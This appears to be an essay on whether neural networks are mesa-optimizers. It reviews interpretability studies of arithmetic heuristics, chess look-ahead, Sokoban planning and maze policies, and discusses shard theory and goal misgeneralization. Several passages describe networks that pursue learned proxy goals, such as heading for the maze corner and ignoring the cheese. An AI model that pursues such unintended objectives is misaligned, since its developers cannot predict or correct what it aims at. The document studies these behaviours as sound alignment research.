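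A route planner that compares roads on request is a direct optimizer, and a network trained on a million pairs of towns with their best routes is an amortized one. An outsider can test for the differences between them. Extra time helps the planner on a hard question, but the network performs the same fixed computation on every question. If the user decides to avoid tolls, changing the objective U is enough for the planner, whereas the network needs new training data. When the roads are unlike those in the training data, the planner still works if its map is right, and the network works only as far as its training generalizes.

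The distinction favors the heuristic-bundle objection for a network trained to output posteriors in one pass. Such a network can give the right probabilities in the wet-grass example without listing any causes. The loss measures how good an answer is, but the network need not contain a copy of that measure. A 32-layer network also performs 32 rounds of computation however hard the question is, so it can do little open-ended search.

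But "amortized" describes how developers obtained the function f, which doesn't settle how f computes its answers. Running a short search might be a good way to approximate the result of a longer one, so only examining the network's internals can show whether f searches.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers examine a network's internals with probes and interventions. The probes in the studies below are trained to predict a variable chosen by the experimenter from the network's activations, not its weights. A linear probe gives each possible value k of the variable a score, w_k · g, by multiplying each activation in the list g by a learned weight and adding the results. Because the probe is so simple, accurate predictions suggest that the network has already done most of the computation needed to determine the variable.

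Even if a probe can recover the distance to the exit from a network's activations, the network may not use that distance. In the training mazes, certain wall patterns correlate with certain distances. A probe might therefore recover the distance quite accurately from a network that detects walls and applies its rules, even if distance plays no part in how the network chooses moves. To check whether the probe is computing the distance itself, experimenters can train the same probe on the raw input or on a network with random parameters for comparison.

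In an intervention, an experimenter changes an activation and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The experimenter may set the activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value from a run on a different input (activation patching), or push it in a chosen direction (steering). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a part of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A detector of bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to those mentions. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model, checked that the part's strongest responses occurred only for this bridge. They then amplified its activation, and the model answered a question about the most caloric food at McDonald's with the Golden Gate Bridge.

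An intervention can change a network's decision without showing that the network has a mesa-objective. If an experimenter forces a network to represent "turn left" and it turns left, she has found a representation of the decision, which a bundle of rules could also produce. To find a criterion the network uses to choose between options, she has to change how one option scores and see the choice move toward or away from that option. Large changes can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a fair test compares them with random changes of similar size.

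### Rules that add up to arithmetic

The best-known evidence for a bundle comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with no extra training on arithmetic (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models read and write each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama3-8B) as a single token, so they produce the answer in one step.

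Patching showed that a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Layers of neurons then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce the correct answer. Most of them respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B is highly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range.

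Such rules can pick out an exact answer when they overlap. As an invented example, suppose a network is computing 226 minus 68. One rule favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results from 140 to 160, and a third favors results that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three, so the network gets the right answer without carrying a digit or checking whether any candidate equals 226 minus 68.

Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for Llama3-8B, but that figure is for the whole circuit, including the attention heads and the early layers. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the score of the correct answer kept 96% of its normal level, relative to a baseline with everything averaged. The evidence for the rules themselves comes from classification and ablation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each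 operation to at least one type of rule. When all neurons of one type were removed, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Removing neurons whose rules applied to the particular problem did much more damage than removing the same number of others, and in Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The errors also look like those of a voting scheme. Llama3-8B had more relevant rule neurons on problems it got wrong than on problems it got right, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. A procedure such as column subtraction would more naturally fail at a particular step.

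This is good evidence that these models use a bundle for short arithmetic, though people chose the types of rule by eye, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a rule on 60% of prompts. A model that reads one digit at a time might also do something else. The result is weaker evidence against search in general, because people don't subtract by listing possible answers and scoring them, so one wouldn't expect search to appear in arithmetic. It does weaken the argument from brevity, that training tends to find the compact general procedure. A compact procedure for subtraction exists, but training produced thousands of overlapping rules instead.

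Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that further training replaces the bundle of heuristics in Pythia. The model used the same kinds of rules for arithmetic from the earliest version that was any good at it, at 23,000 training steps, to the final one, at 143,000. Something like that replacement does happen in small networks that first memorize their examples and much later, quite suddenly, learn a rule that generalizes. Researchers call this grokking, and Beckmann and Queloz note that a measure of the network's complexity falls at the same moment.

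### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a better place to look for search because strong play often depends on what happens several moves later. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, with the tree search switched off. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Developers had trained it to match the results of tree searches, so it is an amortized optimizer in the literal sense.

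The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for the square where a piece will land on the third move, counting both players' moves, should matter before anyone has moved. The experimenters collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. They made a corrupted copy of each puzzle with one small change to the board, then copied activations from the corrupted run into the normal run, one square at a time.

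In one of the middle layers, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55. An attention head in a later layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random parameters.

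Look-ahead alone does not establish search, which requires comparing several candidates. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. A network that works out the consequences of one promising move and then plays it has at most one candidate. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to the missing evidence, reporting that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences, although how it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. The heuristics essay leaves open whether Leela learned to look ahead in general or stored many patterns that each span several moves. Under either explanation, considering several sequences would meet the requirement for multiple candidates, but it is still unknown what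 scores them.

A further experiment shows that the result of looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would play if the computation stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output did not. With filters like those in the earlier study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

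The look-ahead machinery was working in these positions. The third move's square had the same unusual importance, and a probe could still identify the move up to 79% of the time. But the late layers increasingly favored cautious play, such as protecting one's own king, and the winning move was often a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved, so caution was sometimes right. They established the causal effect in only one network and measured caution with formulas from another chess program.

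The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. So the network contained a standard that would have picked the right move, but its choice didn't follow it. Training didn't favor caution here either. When the experimenters ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the solution. The most likely explanation is that a habit that works in ordinary games carries over to rare positions where it fails. The network therefore meets the third condition, that the scores determine which candidate shapes the output, on some inputs but not others.

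### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in the following studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. They are recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly, three times per move.

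In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning before looking for it. To count as planning, the network must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, whether a box will ever leave it and in which direction, and whether the player will ever enter it and from where. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations.

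The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They also improve if the experimenters make the player stand still for the first five moves, which gives the network extra time. One would expect this behavior from direct optimization but not from simple recall.

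To test whether the planned routes affect what the network does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations to erase the short route and suggest the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. When they changed the planned route of a box instead, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans therefore guide the network's actions. There is less evidence that the network *evaluates* plans, and it consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a problematic route with a better one.

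In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use the weights of a network of the same type to explain how it builds its routes. The network stores its plans in grids of numbers called channels, and a high number on a square of a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as route channels. When they stopped these from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 route channels chosen at random.

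A plan develops as follows:

1. Boxes and targets activate the squares next to them.
2. Each active square activates the next one in the same direction and, more weakly, squares that would continue the route around a corner.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase a dead end.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

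The chess studies lacked the last step. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within a couple of moves. When the experimenters cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network uses those connections to compare candidate routes on the same input.

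### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer, and they identify the strength of the activations as its learned value function. Their claim deserves to be taken seriously because they located both a plan and something that ranks options. Other researchers had applied the term to networks that fit a regression to examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't regard that as agentic.

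The network favors routes that connect box and target quickly and strongly, whereas training rewarded short routes by deducting 0.1 points per move. The activations don't record a route's length, but shorter routes usually win because activity spreads only a few squares at a time, so a short route connects sooner. The experimenters separated the two preferences by planting half-finished routes in the network's memory. When a 13-square route and a 7-square route each lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter one. The two preferences match in almost any level the network would meet on its own, so training would not have corrected this proxy, just as it would not have corrected the one learned by the button-pressing network in the lamp example.

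By the 2019 definition, the network clearly meets the conditions about candidates and selection, but whether it explicitly represents a criterion is arguable. Its activations work as scores, but the same numbers also hold the plan, so an experimenter can't lower a route's score without also weakening the route's representation in the plan. The preference for short routes comes from the speed at which activity spreads and isn't stored as a number anywhere. The searching maze network is a much clearer case than this real one, because it has a distance for each corridor that someone could change from 9 to 2.

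It is also unclear whether one criterion governs everything the network does. The network chooses among routes for a box, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it switches from one box to another. Moving the player or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and they found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels. They did find the same main structures in four more separately trained networks. All of these networks share a grid-like recurrent design that suits the game unusually well, and a network with a different design might learn something else. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man game.

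### Search made out of rules

The arithmetic and Sokoban results are compatible, although they seem to support opposite sides. Each step of the Sokoban network's planning is a simple local rule, such as "if a box will move right from this square, it will probably move right from the next one too". Someone who examined these rules one at a time would correctly report a bundle of heuristics, but together the rules extend routes, drop dead ends and choose between alternatives. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* allows that a network may well search or plan, using heuristics to do so.

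Finding simple rules doesn't show that a network never searches. The critic also has to show that the rules don't combine into a comparison of options, which Nikankin and colleagues come close to doing for arithmetic. They found rules that add support directly to the answers, and removing the relevant rules destroyed the network's ability to answer. The essay concedes that any computation can be broken down into heuristics if enough of them are allowed. With no limit on their number, the hypothesis is consistent with every finding, including the discovery of a mesa-optimizer, so it can't count against one. The essay also warns that researchers can find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, so published results probably overstate how common simple rules are.

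It is also unsafe to infer from evidence of search that a network generally searches and acts on the result. Sandmann and colleagues' chess puzzles show that a network can compute the right continuation and still output something else. A researcher who found the look-ahead and assumed the network would play the move it had computed would have predicted thousands of moves wrongly. Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected difficult puzzles and make no claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, so their evidence supports only the claim that it searches on positions like those they tested.

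An experiment on two candidates at once would distinguish a search from a vote among heuristics. The experimenter shows that both candidates are present on the same input, makes one score worse by a standard that applies to both, and checks whether the choice changes. She then repeats the test on inputs unlike the training data, where a stored pattern would probably fail. The Sokoban studies do most of this. The arithmetic study didn't need to, and none of these studies does it for a language model.

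### Search across many passes

Everything so far concerns computation inside a network before it produces one move or one token. Language models that reason in writing produce thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Sandmann and colleagues mention a description of such a model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, much as Leela's network guides a tree search. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce the chains that succeeded, so it can later recall what it first found by searching.

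Suppose someone asks such a model to plan a trip, and it writes out three itineraries, adds up the cost of each and recommends the cheapest. The candidates, the criterion and the selection are all in the text, though each token might still come from a bundle of heuristics. An experimenter who examined only the step that produced the recommendation might find a rule for repeating the name of whatever the text has just called cheapest, and conclude that the network compares nothing. That conclusion would be correct for that step but not for the whole system, which compared the itineraries in the text it wrote.

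The Scientist AI design raises the same difficulty whenever its Predictor calls the Explainer. Even if every call were pure recall, the system as a whole would still be comparing candidates.

An experimenter can intervene on written search without special tools by changing one of the prices in the text and letting the model continue. If another itinerary becomes cheaper and the recommendation stays the same, the written comparison didn't determine it. If the recommendation changes, price did determine the choice, but that criterion came from the request, since the same model would compare travel times if asked for the fastest trip.

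## Checking whether one objective governs in every context: shard theory

Shard theorists think training can leave a network with several learned influences, each tied to the kind of situation that produced it. Such a network could switch criteria between situations without a request, whereas a trip-planning model can switch from comparing prices to comparing travel times because the user's request sets the criterion. The AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in 2022 as an account of how people come to value things, and they also apply it to trained networks.

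Shard theory conflicts with the last of the four conditions for a single mesa-objective, that the same criterion operates on every input. The theory could still be true of a network that meets the other three.

### How reward builds an influence

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward center, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Credit assignment is the step that determines which thoughts to strengthen. After enough smiles, the person is more likely to have those thoughts in similar situations, and that tendency is a shard.

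A shard can come to involve foresight. In Pope and Turner's example, which *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to model where it might be. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes how shards become linked. In its example, a baby has learned to reach for a bright red lollipop, and one day its crying brings a lollipop close enough to set off the reaching. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying as well.

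A simple learning rule shows why these influences would be tied to context. Suppose a robot sees a piece of litter and can either pick it up or walk past. It adds up the weights of whatever features are present, such as "litter in view" and "in the park", to get a score z, and it picks up the litter with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All the weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. If the robot picks up the litter and receives a reward R, a policy-gradient algorithm changes the weight of each feature i by

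Δw_i = α · R · (1 − p) · x_i

Here α is the step size, and x_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. With α and R both equal to 1, a single rewarded pickup in the park raises each of the two weights to 0.5. The probability of picking up litter is now 0.73 in the park and 0.62 in a kitchen, where the litter is visible but the park feature is absent, so the habit carries over to the kitchen more weakly.

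When several shards are active at once, they affect which plan the agent adopts, which Pope and Turner call bidding. A juice shard might bring back a memory of where the pouch was, because that memory previously led to plans that ended in juice. The theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or how the bids combine.

The planning can be sophisticated. Turner thinks an agent made of shards may often make decisions by modeling their consequences. He distinguishes this from searching under an objective that stays fixed across situations, which he doubts such an agent does. This separates shard theory from the strict form of the heuristic-bundle objection, which holds that the network never compares candidates.

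### Reward as a cause of behavior

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that a network trained on reward will try to get reward. In the litter example, the reward appears only in the rule that changes the weights. When the robot detects a paper cup, it computes z from what is in front of it, and nothing in that computation refers to reward. In a similar case of Turner's, rewarding a system for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash, seeking it and putting it away.

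He concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He also concludes that reward is not a utility function, meaning a scale of how good different outcomes are, because reward "chisels" computations into the network. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay that judges the theory one claim at a time, adds a thought experiment in which the developers replace the reward with zero forever. Some algorithms would then stop changing the network, and it would go on behaving as before. An agent that was after reward, and noticed the change, would have no reason to carry on.

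The argument is convincing for algorithms that only make rewarded actions more likely, like the one in the example, but less so for others. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out that the game-playing algorithms MuZero and EfficientZero seem to search for actions with a high predicted value, so an estimate of future reward does affect their choices. Critics also argue that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for the reward match it on all of them, which should favor networks that represent the reward itself.

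Even where Turner is right, his argument doesn't show that a network has several objectives. Hubinger and colleagues had already said that a mesa-objective can differ from the reward. Reinforcement could also strengthen a planner with one fixed criterion, if its plans were the ones that earned reward. The claim that different objectives govern in different contexts therefore needs separate evidence.

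Turner uses the same argument against the common division of the alignment problem into outer alignment (finding a reward or loss that captures what people want) and inner alignment (getting the network to pursue it). He thinks this division makes the problem harder than necessary. If training won't produce a network that maximizes the reward, developers only need a reward that shapes the network well, even if it would be unsafe to maximize, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Shard theorists add that a network built to maximize an evaluation might end up pursuing high evaluations instead of what they were supposed to measure.

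Hubinger has replied that a well-chosen reward is worth having even if no network maximizes it, because it is less likely to diverge from what people want as systems grow more capable. That seems right about choosing rewards, but the division between inner and outer objectives makes attributions harder to judge. Asking whether the inner objective matches the outer one makes sense only if there is one inner objective. If a network has several influences, an evaluator has to ask the question about each one and also find out when each is active.

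### Three outcomes and no ranking

Suppose a toddler likes juice, a ball and her aunt's company, and has mostly enjoyed the juice in the kitchen, the ball in the playroom and her aunt's company in the living room. Each liking influences what she does, with a strength of 3 in the room where it formed and 1 in the other two, and the strongest influence determines her choice.

| Room | Options | Strengths | Choice |
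| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | juice or ball | 3 and 1 | A over B |
| Playroom | ball or aunt | 3 and 1 | B over C |
| Living room | aunt or juice | 3 and 1 | C over A |

No ranking of the three outcomes fits these choices. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C, but in the living room she chooses C over A. A ranking can fit her choices only if juice in the kitchen and juice in the living room count as different outcomes.

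The toddler may still search over possible actions in every room. In the kitchen, she might consider climbing on a chair, asking her father, or screaming, and choose whichever seems most likely to get her juice. That process has candidates, a criterion and a selection, and someone who studied her only in the kitchen could reasonably report that her objective was juice.

It is the change in strengths that produces the cycle, not the number of influences. If the influences simply add up, the score of an outcome o in a context c is

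S(o, c) = Σ_i g_i(c) · v_i(o)

where v_i(o) is how much influence i favors the outcome and g_i(c) is how active that influence is in the context. If every g_i stays the same, or they all rise and fall together in proportion, the order of the outcomes never changes. A network with a thousand such influences would have one objective with a thousand parts. So a researcher who finds several influences inside a network has not yet refuted the attribution of a single mesa-objective. She also has to show that their relative strengths change with the situation.

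### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The best-known test of shard theory on a trained network is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner proposed and supervised. The paper studies a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the coin-game experiment, had trained the network. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, takes the whole maze as input, and has no memory of earlier moves.

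During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. When the experimenters placed the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes to neither.

To see what its choice depended on, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training area and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if it was

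- far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the split, or
- far from the split in a straight line.

A statistical model using these three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors than that baseline.

The distance between the cheese and the corner had the strongest effect. The team's first account of the work, a 2023 post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, illustrates this with two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't go two squares out of its way. A natural explanation under shard theory is that the attraction to cheese formed when the cheese was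 near the corner and is strongest in similar situations.

The straight-line distance between the split and the cheese is the most theoretically interesting factor. If the mouse placed one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and discounted each by the number of steps to reach it, only the length of the path would matter. Before the project began, Turner used shard theory to predict that visual closeness would matter as well, and the first results supported this prediction. The team later became less confident. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving straight-line distance out of the statistical model did not reduce its accuracy, and Turner said he should not have presented the effect as a headline result.

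The other distances don't rule out a single objective either. An objective such as "get the cheese, which is worth more near the corner, or else go to the corner" would produce much of the same behavior. The team thought that any such formula would have to be suspiciously contrived, and they suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. But they acknowledged that their statistics, which cover one decision per maze, can't show whether its goal stays the same from one step to the next. The study doesn't show a cycle like the toddler's.

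It does refute the two simple attributions an observer would try first. Someone who watched only the training mazes might have said that the mouse was trying to reach the cheese, or that it was trying to reach the corner, and either claim would have led to many wrong predictions.

### What changing the activations did

Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations about halfway through, where it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels in which high values track the cheese's location.

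They tested these channels by swapping in activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly by carrying the cheese's location, although they seem to carry something else too. The difference was much smaller on a cruder measure in the first post, the average change in the probabilities of all moves (1.26% compared with 0.88%).

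Next, they changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, setting a value in channel 55 to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. They measured the effect as an average of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the target. In 13×13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

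In another experiment, they recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference each time the network chose a move. This made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect. A similar difference for the corner attracted the mouse to the corner when they added it, but didn't repel the mouse when they subtracted it. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects, without the two interfering. Random changes of similar size just made the mouse's behavior less coherent.

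A commenter on the first post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner answered that a motivation has to consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that "cheese-seeking" is shorthand for the whole circuit that draws the mouse to a target. That is a fair account of motivation, but the edit to channel 55 doesn't rule out a single fixed desire for cheese, because a mouse with that desire would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its information about where the cheese was. Subtracting the cheese difference probably also changes what the network detects, since it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in about the same place.

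Showing that a shard's strength depends on context would require changing how much the cheese influences the agent's behavior while keeping the cheese and its representation fixed. The study comes closest with the combined edit, because it suggests that the attractions to the cheese and to the corner can be adjusted separately.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later project on the same network, raises doubt about how separate the cheese and corner shards are. It reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer act as instructions to go up, down, left or right. These channels point toward the cheese when it is in the top-right area, but often point the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. This layer could be where competition between a cheese shard and a corner shard is resolved. The channels could also follow a single path-finding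 rule that works where the cheese was during training and fails elsewhere, in which case the behavior would be better described as a mistake than as two competing goals.

The study also doesn't show that the network searches. Turner thinks search is awkward to implement in a convolutional network of this kind. So the mouse result is weak evidence about the case that matters most for mesa-objectives, a network that compares plans but judges them by different criteria in different situations.

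### Whether the network was too simple

One commenter on these results objected that the network was too weak to be informative about smarter systems. He expected that "it is trying to get the cheese" would become a simpler and more accurate description as performance improved, and that this would happen at or below human level.

Turner replied that the network was strong for its task, since it had reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. A version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had also learned the task, so the network had more capacity than it needed. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and found similar behavior. The results also held broadly for networks trained with the cheese in other areas, from 2×2 to 15×15. Even the 15×15 network sometimes went to the corner, although its training area covered many mazes entirely.

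The commenter then proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. He offered even odds that a medium-sized or larger version would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in the test mazes. Turner said a result above 90% would somewhat surprise him and one above 99% would surprise him very much.

Turner's reply addresses the size of the network but not the narrowness of its training. Going to the cheese and going to the corner coincided in every training maze, so training did not favor one over the other. The commenter predicted that training with cheese in a few other places would make the mouse nearly always go to the cheese, and Turner agreed that scattering it over 25 random squares would probably bring the network closer to that. Similarly, in the coin game, a couple of percent of varied episodes were enough to correct the goal.

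This doesn't contradict shard theory, which implies that rewarding a network in more contexts will build an influence that is active in more contexts. But it limits what the maze study can show about models with broad training. If one influence is active in every context and outweighs the others, calling it a shard leads to the same predictions as calling it the network's objective. Whether influences start out separate is a different question from whether they later merge in this way.

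### A network with several targets

A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, comes from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It uses a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The network has only five convolutional layers, but it masters the game.

In a test maze with no locks, it could have gone straight to the gem. It took the blue key first 93% of the time. Collecting that key was only useful in training because it opened a lock, and the habit persisted where there was no lock to open. An observer who had attributed the objective "get the gem" would have been wrong, as shard theory would lead one to expect. (The attribution "collect everything in the usual order" would have done well, and it is a single goal.)

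The network's internals fit the theory less well. When the experimenter placed each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. Their activity over time was almost identical, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers. A second method, which tries to break activations down into more specific features, also found no separate features for the four objects.

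Strongly negative activations marked the regions the player still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected each item. Setting them to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze sent the player down the fourth arm every time. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer could also change the player's target. With an offset of 4.8, the player went for the green key 94% of the time. That offset probably imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone, but it also puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

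The network's target changes with context. The network uses the same components to pursue different targets, rather than having a separate part for each that competes with the others. Most of the results come from one version of one small network, and a larger one might be organized differently.

### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

When Beren Millidge first read about shard theory, he was confused about why a network would repeat rewarded behavior instead of pursuing reward. The distinction between direct and amortized optimization cleared this up, but it didn't explain why the behavior should split into shards, or what it would mean for them to compete. His best interpretation was that training builds loosely connected subnetworks that each promote some action, and that the network's output stage selects between them.

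He also described two alternatives to shards. Every reward might slightly adjust the whole network, leaving one big circuit with no separable parts. Or the network might use most of its computation to process the input, first determining what kind of situation it is in and then producing the one action that fits. The evidence he knew of was mixed, since circuits were tightly interwoven in image classifiers but somewhat more separable in language models. The key-collecting network looks more like his alternatives than like a set of shards.

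Some of the theory's claims are therefore more substantive than others. The claim that reward acts by strengthening computations is close to a description of how policy-gradient algorithms work. But the theory also predicts that narrow training leaves behind influences tied to the training situations, and results from both maze networks support this. Defenders are right that this prediction limits what one can explain by citing a shard, because an influence should appear in situations that resemble the ones that formed it. For example, people in experiments have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, but nobody expects a picture of a dog to have the same effect.

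The claim that these influences are distinct parts that bid against each other is much less precise, because there is no agreed definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that reinforcement learning produces shards in the broad sense, but finds it hard to derive predictions from that definition that are both testable and non-obvious. It notes that Turner himself has said it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a theory.

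The human evidence is also largely inconclusive. Critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems to count against the view that people learn their values from experience. Turner replies to objections of this kind that genes can affect how the brain learns without specifying what it learns to value. That is plausible, so heritability alone isn't strong evidence against the theory.

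Turner has also claimed that thinking in terms of shards predicts GPT-4's behavior better than treating it as a system that pursues one set of consequences, and he offered to bet on it. Experiments on small maze networks can't settle that claim. The toddler example suggests a test that would work on a language model as well as on a mouse. Researchers would reward a network for reaching A in one kind of setting, B in a second and C in a third, without ever making it choose between them. They would then offer it A or B in the first setting, B or C in the second, and C or A in the third. If the influences are tied to their settings, the network should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The training must not reward this cycle, since any network that learned its task would then show one.

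The experimenter would have to repeat every choice many times, because a network that chose at random between each pair of three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If a network with such a divided history still followed one ranking in all three settings, and in new ones, that would be strong evidence against shard theory. The evidence would be even stronger if changing one stored value altered the network's choices in every setting.

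## Checking whether contextual drives merge into one goal

A network that shows the toddler's cycle today might stop showing it after more training. The main reply to shard theorists and defenders of the heuristic-bundle view is that a network may start out with many drives, but a more capable one will end up with a single goal. If so, finding several drives in one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

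### What reflection does to a drive for diamonds

Alex Turner proposed a way to train an AI that values diamonds. Developers would train it in situations involving diamonds so that it forms a "diamond shard", a contextual drive toward diamonds, and would count on that shard surviving as the system becomes more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that this would work.

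Soares argued that rewarding a system only for finding diamonds would produce a simple robot that steers toward them. To get a system that thinks, developers have to use environments that require thinking, and the rewards there also strengthen drives that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond drive would itself include several attractions, such as to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style and to being near a diamond. Once the system could reflect on its drives, it would have to settle the conflicts between them, and Soares thinks the result depends heavily on how it does that.

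His examples are about people. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Somebody who noticed this conflict might decide to care more about people out of sight, or less about people nearby. The stronger drive doesn't necessarily win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slight unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

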